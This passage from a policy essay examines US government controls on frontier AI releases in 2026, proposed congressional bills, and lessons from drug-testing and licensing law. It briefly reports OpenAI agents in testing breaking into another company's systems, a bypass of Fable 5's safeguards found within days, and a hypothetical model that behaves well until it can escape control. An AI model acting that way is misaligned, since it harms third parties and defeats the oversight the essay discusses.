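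CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "[n]o such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Fortune, and Altman said the company had made many changes during talks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

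### An unpublished framework and a public pledge

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). Under the June order, officials and developers were expected to choose these companies together. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

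Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August and went through it with invited companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The order had classified the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government need not share something with everyone just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, developers would have to keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access to it and log who used it. The framework could therefore restrict what companies do internally as well as what they release.

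The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This firm limit protects the hobbyists and small developers whom critics of licensing worry about. But the danger does not justify the exclusion, because an open model, unlike a closed one, cannot be switched off or recalled once it is released.

Fortune reported that smaller developers complained they had not been kept informed. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). More than a month later, Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. The lack of public information also makes it hard to establish which releases the government has reviewed since GPT-5.6.

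On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and to set up an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and sets no common testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "self-policing" and describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

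On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of this requires a company to wait before releasing a model. But the one-page pledge does not cancel the June order or the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the government could still intervene as it did in June.

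### The security case

Officials had a reasonable argument for moving quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept this ability from the public. The government knew of a way around them within three days of the launch.

The Commerce Department could not have known straight away how serious the problem was. Anthropic distinguishes minor tricks, which unlock requests that its classifiers block only out of caution, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It concluded that this trick was minor, but only after reviewing the evidence with the government and other companies. A pause of two or three weeks is costly but reversible, while the damage from an attack on a hospital or a power grid may be permanent.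 The Department could also name a concrete danger, which Georgia had been unable to do for political candidates who used drugs in *Chandler*.

A staggered release can also give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for much the same reason in April, without a government order. OpenAI also cited safety for its phased launch. It said GPT-5.6 had not reached the "critical" level on the company's scale of hacking ability, but that tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

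These arguments support a pause better than they support the tool the department chose. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have cut off a Canadian engineer protecting an American hospital but not an American criminal. Because it couldn't, the order cut off everyone, including the defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

Anthropic also objected that nobody can yet make a model impossible to manipulate, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Scalia made a similar complaint about the testing of customs officers, that the government's reason already covered far more people than it had chosen to test. So far the government has not applied its reasoning that widely. Fable 5 returned with safeguards that Anthropic still expects people to get around, and GPT-5.6 reached the public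 within two weeks.

Release controls also do not restrict the training of new models. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who expected the gap between companies' internal and public models to widen steadily. If the greatest danger comes from models that developers run internally, release controls apply at the wrong stage.

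### How far the licensing claim holds

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards new frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. People with different politics have made similar complaints. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI lab, who called this arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". It also cites Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser and co-author of the proposal to regulate AI developers as companies, who described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

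OpenAI's experience closely fits the definition of de facto licensing. It had planned an open launch but waited 13 days until officials were satisfied. The White House was right that OpenAI didn't legally need permission, but OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market, and refusing to wait would have been a serious commercial risk. Anthropic was compelled more directly, because a legal order barred it from restoring its models until the government relented.

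Another OpenAI model is evidence against the claim. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with abilities comparable to those of Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports much less political resistance to that release. This might be because OpenAI made the model for security companies and researchers, but Mythos 5 was also limited to selected defenders. A consistent licensing system would probably have treated the two models alike.

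The Center for American Progress has weaker support for its description of a continuing system, because its evidence that officials decide when models come out consists mainly of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and early July. The August framework gives the government a regular way to review models, but an offer of a 30-day review does not give it the power to refuse a release. It is fair to say that the government operated a de facto licence for two companies' most advanced models for a few weeks, and that it still has the means to do so. Because the framework is secret, it is difficult to show whether later releases also depended on approval.

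The group also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. They did not contradict it legally, because Section 3(c) ruled out so little. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about trust, since many people had reasonably read the order as a promise not to require approval.

Its main objection is to the president's discretion. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company that competes with one his family has invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but they are harder to dismiss because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the two disagreed about limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. The restrictions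 on GPT-5.6, however, suggest that the government was not simply punishing Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report in which a source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

### What widened

| Date in 2026 | Models | Firms | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | New models before release | Google, Microsoft, xAI | Agreed voluntary tests |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Banned access by foreign nationals |
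| 26 June | All three versions of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Asked for a limited launch and approved customers |
| August | Closed frontier models with security risks | Invited developers | Offered a review of up to 30 days |
| 29 September | Signatories' advanced models | Six companies | Accepted a pledge of self-policing |

The government's use of power widened most. In about two months, it went from testing models by agreement to forcing two offline, approving another model's customers and reportedly choosing who would get early access to future models. The accord then relied on the companies to police themselves. Policy thus tightened and then loosened within half a year, whereas a simple slippery slope would have led to ever stricter control.

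More models came under review largely because more of them could hack, which was the original danger, though it is doubtful that this explains Terra's review. The description of the danger has also become broader. The June order concerned hacking, the August framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, and the accord includes biological and chemical threats. All of these could harm third parties, so adding them is not necessarily evidence of a slippery slope. But "national security" is vague enough to cover political or commercial aims too, and nobody outside the process can check how officials interpret it.

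The direct restrictions applied to only two firms, both among the most advanced in the world. Many companies with less capable systems will probably remain outside the framework. Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor feared that restrictions would spread to small developers. This has not happened, although six months is a short test.

The action against Anthropic may or may not have led to the restrictions on OpenAI. Both companies had produced models with similar abilities at about the same time, so officials might have approached OpenAI anyway. The earlier case probably better explains why OpenAI agreed. Once the government had shown that it would use export controls, it could get much of the same result by asking. This is close to Volokh's point that a first step can make the next one easier.

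### Congress's proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July. It would require developers of frontier models to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside reviews. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that do the reviews, but the bill would not license the models themselves. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

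News accounts differ on whom the bill would cover. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its duties depend on what a system can do, while WLRN reports that they depend on a company's revenue and resources. The two accounts may be compatible, since the discussion draft published in June placed heavier duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. That draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Numerical thresholds are more useful limits than a word like "severe", because a company can argue that the feared harm falls below them.

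The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill defines these emergencies fairly narrowly, but the department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Of these bills, this one seems to give officials the most room to widen its scope without returning to Congress.

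A draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would come closest to a licence. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the text and were still negotiating how much power to give the government.

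Anthropic circulated its own bill privately in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides first | Role of the courts |
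|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Presumably ordinary review afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Presumably ordinary review afterwards |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The government | The company can challenge a block |
| Anthropic's bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | The government must prove its case first |

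Who has to go to court matters because models stay at the frontier for only a few months. Under the Senate draft, a company could win its case and still lose most of the time in which its model was worth selling. Under Anthropic's bill, a dangerous model could stay available while officials gathered evidence. An order that lapsed after a week or two unless a court confirmed it would reduce both risks. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, with a temporary power to restrict models, compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn the restriction.

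The June export controls would probably not have met the test in the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's bill. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government had evidence of a trick that produced nothing weaker models couldn't also produce, which is far from an imminent catastrophe. The Senate draft might have allowed the controls, depending on how the final text defines "unsafe". The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development and the Kill Switch Act's shutdown orders could apply to a model that is still in testing, which a power to block releases could not. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into another company's systems in July.

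The June discussion draft would override state laws on how companies develop AI, but that provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, Saxena reports. Reports on the four proposals mention no expiry date for the power to stop a model. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November, and said the House might vote in December on a single bill combining the parts of the draft. But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

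Even a carefully limited law might not prevent a repeat of June. If Congress required proof of an imminent catastrophe but left export controls unchanged, an administration without that proof could use export controls instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used".

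## Which limits held, and whether they carry over to AI

Nine of the eleven regimes in the table grew at some stage. Courts stopped the other two, which tested political candidates and welfare applicants.

| Regime | First scope | Later scope | Main driver | Limit relied on | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Train crews, signal staff, dispatchers | Track workers, mechanical inspectors | Accidents, Congress, simpler administration | A list of safety jobs | Partly: the list grew, but cleaners stayed off it |
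| Customs | Armed and drug-interdiction posts | Users of the ship-search database | National drug policy | Evidence of a drug problem | No |
| Federal offices | Top secret clearances | Secret clearances, White House passes | Each case resembled the last | Direct link to danger | Partly: it protected laboratory and Job Corps staff |
| Aircraft repair | Airlines and direct contractors | Subcontractors, foreign stations | The regulator's reading of its rule, then Congress | Wording of the rule | No |
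| Nuclear plants | Workers with unescorted access | Limits on working hours for some of them | Concern about fatigue | Access to protected areas | Hardly tested |
| Schools | Athletes | Choirs and other competitive activities | Local worry about drugs | Warning against further spread | Not for pupils, but it helped adult students |
| Candidates | 14 kinds of state office | None | Setting an example | Concrete danger | Yes |
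| Welfare | Applicants in Michigan and Florida | None | Campaign politics | Special need | Yes |
| Occupations | Doctors, pharmacists, lawyers | About one worker in five | Licensed workers' own interest | Reviews and expiry dates | Reviews partly, dates hardly |
| EU compute threshold | A handful of models | At least 33 | Bigger budgets, cheaper computation | A fixed number | The number held, but coverage grew |
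| US release controls | Two Anthropic models | GPT-5.6, then reviews of closed frontier models | Hacking ability | A clause disclaiming compulsory licences | No: officials used other powers |

The table probably makes limits look weaker than they are. When a limit kept an agency from trying to test its typists, there was no lawsuit, so nobody recorded that the limit had worked.

### The limits, from strongest to weakest

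Independent reviewers with the power to refuse did the most to stop expansion. Courts protected political candidates, welfare applicants, Job Corps cooks and trainee draughtsmen from drug tests that politicians or managers wanted. Reviewers who could only advise also had some success, because legislatures often listened when sunrise reviewers advised against an occupational licence. But reviewers need a demanding standard to apply, and judges had one for drug tests but not for occupational licences.

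Requiring a direct link between role and harm comes second, because it let judges reject part of a programme. They used it to block tests of Army laboratory staff, ships' cooks and most Job Corps employees. They also used it to identify whom the government could test. In the Job Corps case, the D.C. Circuit recalled that it had approved tests for hazardous-materials inspectors because their "exclusive assigned duties" were closely tied to preventing public harm. The requirement failed to limit testing when judges accepted a risk unrelated to the person's duties, as they did for economists with White House passes.

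I would rank a closed statutory list third. A legislature can still expand the list, but it has to do so publicly. Congress had to act before the railway regulator tested track workers and mechanics, whereas Reagan's order let agency heads add jobs themselves. The limit failed mainly in aviation, where the regulator extended testing to subcontractors by reinterpreting its own rule.

Judges could apply the immediacy limit clearly when they asked Wald's question, whether anyone could still step in after a mistake. The railways' last-look rule is probably the best application of this limit. But courts set the limit aside whenever the feared harm was bribery, blackmail or smuggling, so it protected few people whose loyalty was in question.

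Courts mostly used evidence of an actual drug problem as a tie-breaker. The Customs Service, Knox County and Tecumseh all won with little or no such evidence, while the Forest Service lost partly because it had no evidence of a problem among workers in a group of plainly safe jobs. Evidence can also lead to a wider programme, as the post-mortem tests of track workers did.

Severity of harm has more often been used to justify expansion than to limit it. Kennedy never said how many deaths a disaster requires, and the risk of a president's assassination was used to justify drug testing of economists, despite a very weak link between economists and assassins. A numerical threshold in the statute, as in the June draft of a federal AI bill, would make severity a firmer limit.

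Courts say they consider less intrusive alternatives. In the Job Corps case, the D.C. Circuit required an immediate threat that testing only suspected drug users could not practically address, and noted that supervisors can watch office staff every day. But the Army kept its urine tests even though a dexterity test would have been less intrusive, and Marion, Indiana, never had to explain why testing only on suspicion would have been inadequate in Robert Krieg's case.

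Expiry dates are the weakest limit, because legislatures almost always renew a licensing board when its date arrives. The people who benefit from the licence turn up for the vote, and few others notice it.

### A frontier model, a small model and an airline's agent

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks. The developer sells access through its own servers. A start-up trains a much smaller model on the frontier model's answers and publishes the weights. An airline buys access to the frontier model and uses it as a customer-service agent that can look up bookings and pay refunds of up to $200.

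Two of these systems are easy to judge by severity. The frontier model could help someone shut down a hospital, while the airline's agent can lose $200 at a time. The small model may or may not have learned the hacking skill, so nobody can judge it by severity until it has been tested.

On Wald's question of immediacy, the small model is more dangerous than the frontier model if it can hack nearly as well, because nobody can recall its weights. The developer can cut off a suspicious customer or switch the frontier model off, although an attack may already be under way. The airline can correct a bad refund the next day. Wald treated harm that depends on a chain of later events as remote, which could include harm from either hacking model, because a criminal would have to choose to misuse it. This objection does not apply when a system acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

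The direct link is much harder to apply to AI. Tests of this kind depend on a person's role, not her abilities. A railway knows a driver's duties before hiring one, and someone who can fly a plane needs no medical certificate until she wants to fly. A general-purpose model has no fixed role, so it can process a ticket refund for one user and search for security flaws for the next. If a regulator counted everything a user might ask for, it could require a licence for almost any capable model, much as the blackmail theory could cover almost anyone with a building pass.

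The nearest substitute is a link between a measured ability and a named harm. The regulator would ask whether the system can cause that harm with the tools, permissions and safeguards it will have in use. The frontier model clearly can. The airline's agent runs on the same weights, but its only tool is the booking system, so it should need no licence as long as customers can't talk it into writing attack code. That condition needs testing, since researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days. The regulator should not assume that the small model has the skill just because the model it learned from does. The Forest Service made a similar mistake when it assumed that all its employees had duties that only some had.

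The evidence requirement runs into the problem of a first catastrophe. A regulator that had to wait for a major attack could license the frontier model only after the damage. A clean record is also less reassuring than it sounds. By mid-2025 there were at least 33 models above the EU's threshold. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them would is

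0.95^33 ≈ 0.18.

So a risk that almost nobody would accept could easily be absent from the record. And since newer models can do more, the safety of older models is weak evidence that newer ones are safe.

Even drug-testing law never consistently required a past disaster. In *Chandler*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected that the dangers Georgia cited were hypothetical, but accepted that searching everyone may be reasonable where the risk is "substantial and real", as at airports. For an AI model, controlled tests, near misses and harm done by weaker systems can help to show that a risk is real. It must also be possible for a model to pass the tests, or the regulator will repeat the Customs Service's reasoning, in which no result could count against the programme. The regulator therefore needs to set the pass mark in advance and compare the model with what the public already has.

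This works fairly well for hacking but fails for dangers that nobody knows how to test for, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control. A government then has to act on theory or wait, and nothing in the drug-testing cases shows how to avoid that choice.

The frontier model's developer has milder means available. It can watch for suspicious requests, block individual users and give defenders early access, measures roughly comparable to testing railway workers on suspicion. Consumer law can deal with the airline's agent. But nobody can supervise the small model's users once its weights are public, so the only options are to repair vulnerable software before release or to stop publication.

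If applied faithfully, the limits could therefore justify stricter control of a start-up's small open model than of a giant company's closed one. Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor feared this result, and here it would follow from the original danger, without a slippery slope. A comparison with models that are already free to download, like the one Larsen made with Llama 2, would limit this effect.

A closed list would have to name abilities instead of model sizes. "Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws" covers the frontier model, leaves out the airline's agent and covers the small model only if it fails a test. A compute threshold would probably miss the small model. Expiry dates may suit AI better than they suited barbers, because an alarming ability can become commonplace within months. But a licensed company that gained from keeping competitors out would have the same reason to lobby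 for renewal.

### Free speech

People who challenged drug tests could rely on a personal right, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, so the government had to justify each programme. Refusing to license an AI model doesn't involve a search, so a developer would have to rely on free speech, due process, limits on the power Congress can delegate, and court review of agency decisions.

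Free speech protections could restrict a licence most, but the law is unsettled. *Governing AI R&D* notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The usual starting point is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a researcher challenged the licence he needed to export his encryption program. A district judge agreed that the rule restrained his speech in advance. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. On this basis, *Governing AI R&D* concludes that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights. The institute that supervised the research cautions in its introduction to Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that the work is a starting point in a field outside the institute's expertise.

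The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) had made much the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He extended the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that a model's weights don't express anyone's ideas, because no person writes them and experts can barely begin to interpret them, and that a safety law restricts weights because of what they can do. The three disagreed about whether California's SB 1047 was good policy but thought courts should uphold it.

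The lawyer Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny*, replied that a language model is data that encodes a huge body of speech. Developers choose what goes into that body and how much weight to give it, so a model trained only on Fox News would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court had just confirmed that curating other people's speech is itself protected, even when algorithms do it. Paradis argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He would still let lawmakers target hazardous uses, and he notes that national-security laws sometimes survive the test.

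His argument is persuasive against a law that judges models by their opinions or training texts. It is weaker against a licence that depends on hacking ability, because a model can fail that test regardless of which news channel it was trained on. The comparison with photographs is also limited, because it leaves out the harm a model could do by breaking into a hospital's computers.

A similar dispute concerns what models produce. Salib argues that a model's output is not the speech of any protected speaker, and so deserves only the weaker protection that the law gives to listening and to tools for speaking. According to TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, the public has a constitutional right to receive the information that models produce. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues instead from the developer's rights. Anthropic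 trains Claude on a written statement of values, so a government that demanded a model with different values would be forcing the company to express them. This would be a good defence against government demands about a model's character, but a weaker one when the concern is that the model is too good at hacking.

Even if models count as speech, a licensing requirement could survive a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* treats licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, accept court review and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A rule that applies regardless of a model's message needs only a substantial connection to an important public interest. A rule about particular content, such as instructions for a bioweapon, would face strict scrutiny. The paper's best precedent for upholding such a rule is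 a 2010 ruling that let Congress ban even peaceful legal training for terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. The Supreme Court demanded much more when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, requiring it to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Biological weapons seem close enough to the terrorism case, but a court may find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

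These safeguards would provide some of the protection that the direct link provided in drug testing. The reputation clause in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would probably have failed the demand for clear standards, and a compulsory framework has little chance of meeting that demand if it is unpublished. But a company has to sue before a judge can apply the safeguards, and in June OpenAI agreed to wait. Replacing the licence with a duty to disclose wouldn't avoid the issue either, because disclosure rules may also violate the First Amendment, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

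Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how much a court's ruling can depend on the government's motive. The company sued in two courts after the department declared it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, under another law, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. Both cases concern government purchasing, where the government has more freedom than it would have as a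 licensing authority.

### Due process, delegated power and agency review

Due process gives a developer a fair procedure, but it does little to limit which models need a licence. *Governing AI R&D* cites a 1971 case in which Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents. The Supreme Court ruled that the state must first hold a hearing on whether the driver might have been at fault. A developer that already held a licence could probably demand a hearing before losing it, except in an emergency. Officials may seize diseased food, for example, before they hear from its owner. A developer that had never held a licence would have a much weaker claim. The paper also suggests that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement. This would strengthen the regulator, unlike a sunset date on the regulator's own powers.

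In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told the company its reasons and let it respond. Secret standards would be easier to challenge on due process grounds than strict ones.

Limits on delegated power strongly constrain an agency that acts without new authority from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* finds that no agency has authority to license AI models in general, so one that based such a licence on an old statute would probably lose in court under the major questions doctrine. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a law that clearly authorises the licence. A related rule, the nondelegation doctrine, forbids Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, but *Legal Considerations* notes that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter version,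 in which Congress would have to make all the important policy decisions itself.

Officials may not need a new licence if they can use an existing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an official's account that the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause its release in June and failed. The administration then imposed export controls, which covered even the company's own foreign employees.

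The supply-chain ruling has similar implications. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the ruling may let officials use a power associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions they dislike. Judge Henderson dissented for much the same reason, arguing that Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage. In 2007 she wrote the opinion that let the aviation regulator extend its rules to subcontractors at any tier. Her two opinions concern different statutes, and the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine between them, but they show how far the protection against such extensions depends on how a particular judge reads a particular law.

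Courts can also strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. This is the closest equivalent to Scalia's demand for evidence. It is a weaker test because an agency can successfully defend a rule with a reasonable prediction, but that also makes it better suited to rules meant to prevent a first catastrophe.

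The difficulty with applying these limits to AI is that they are slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. That is up to 240 days, not counting drafting, and getting permission to collect information from developers can take a further 208. *Governing AI R&D* therefore recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from public comment and White House review. The loss would be smaller than it appears, since railways and transit agencies used the comment period to ask for wider drug testing. A duty to explain each extension to a court seems more worth keeping.

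### Making a first step safer

Constitutional limits can also help people who want a modest licence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh describes voters who would accept gun registration on its merits but reject it because they fear confiscation. He calls it the "slippery slope inefficiency" when such fears defeat a policy that most people like. A constitutional right to own guns makes confiscation less likely, so some of those voters can support registration. Similarly, a firm constitutional ruling that the government may never refuse a licence because of a model's opinions would address one of the main fears about AI licensing. A promise in an ordinary statute would reassure people less, because a later Congress could repeal it.

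Volokh cautions that this reassurance works only for people who trust the courts. Scalia's warning in *Vernonia* protected other pupils for just seven years. Volokh adds that a right can grow until it blocks the modest measure it was supposed to make acceptable. If judges adopted Paradis's view that a language model is pure speech, they might strike down even a narrow licence requirement for models with hacking ability. Supporters of licensing may therefore oppose the right that would reassure their critics.
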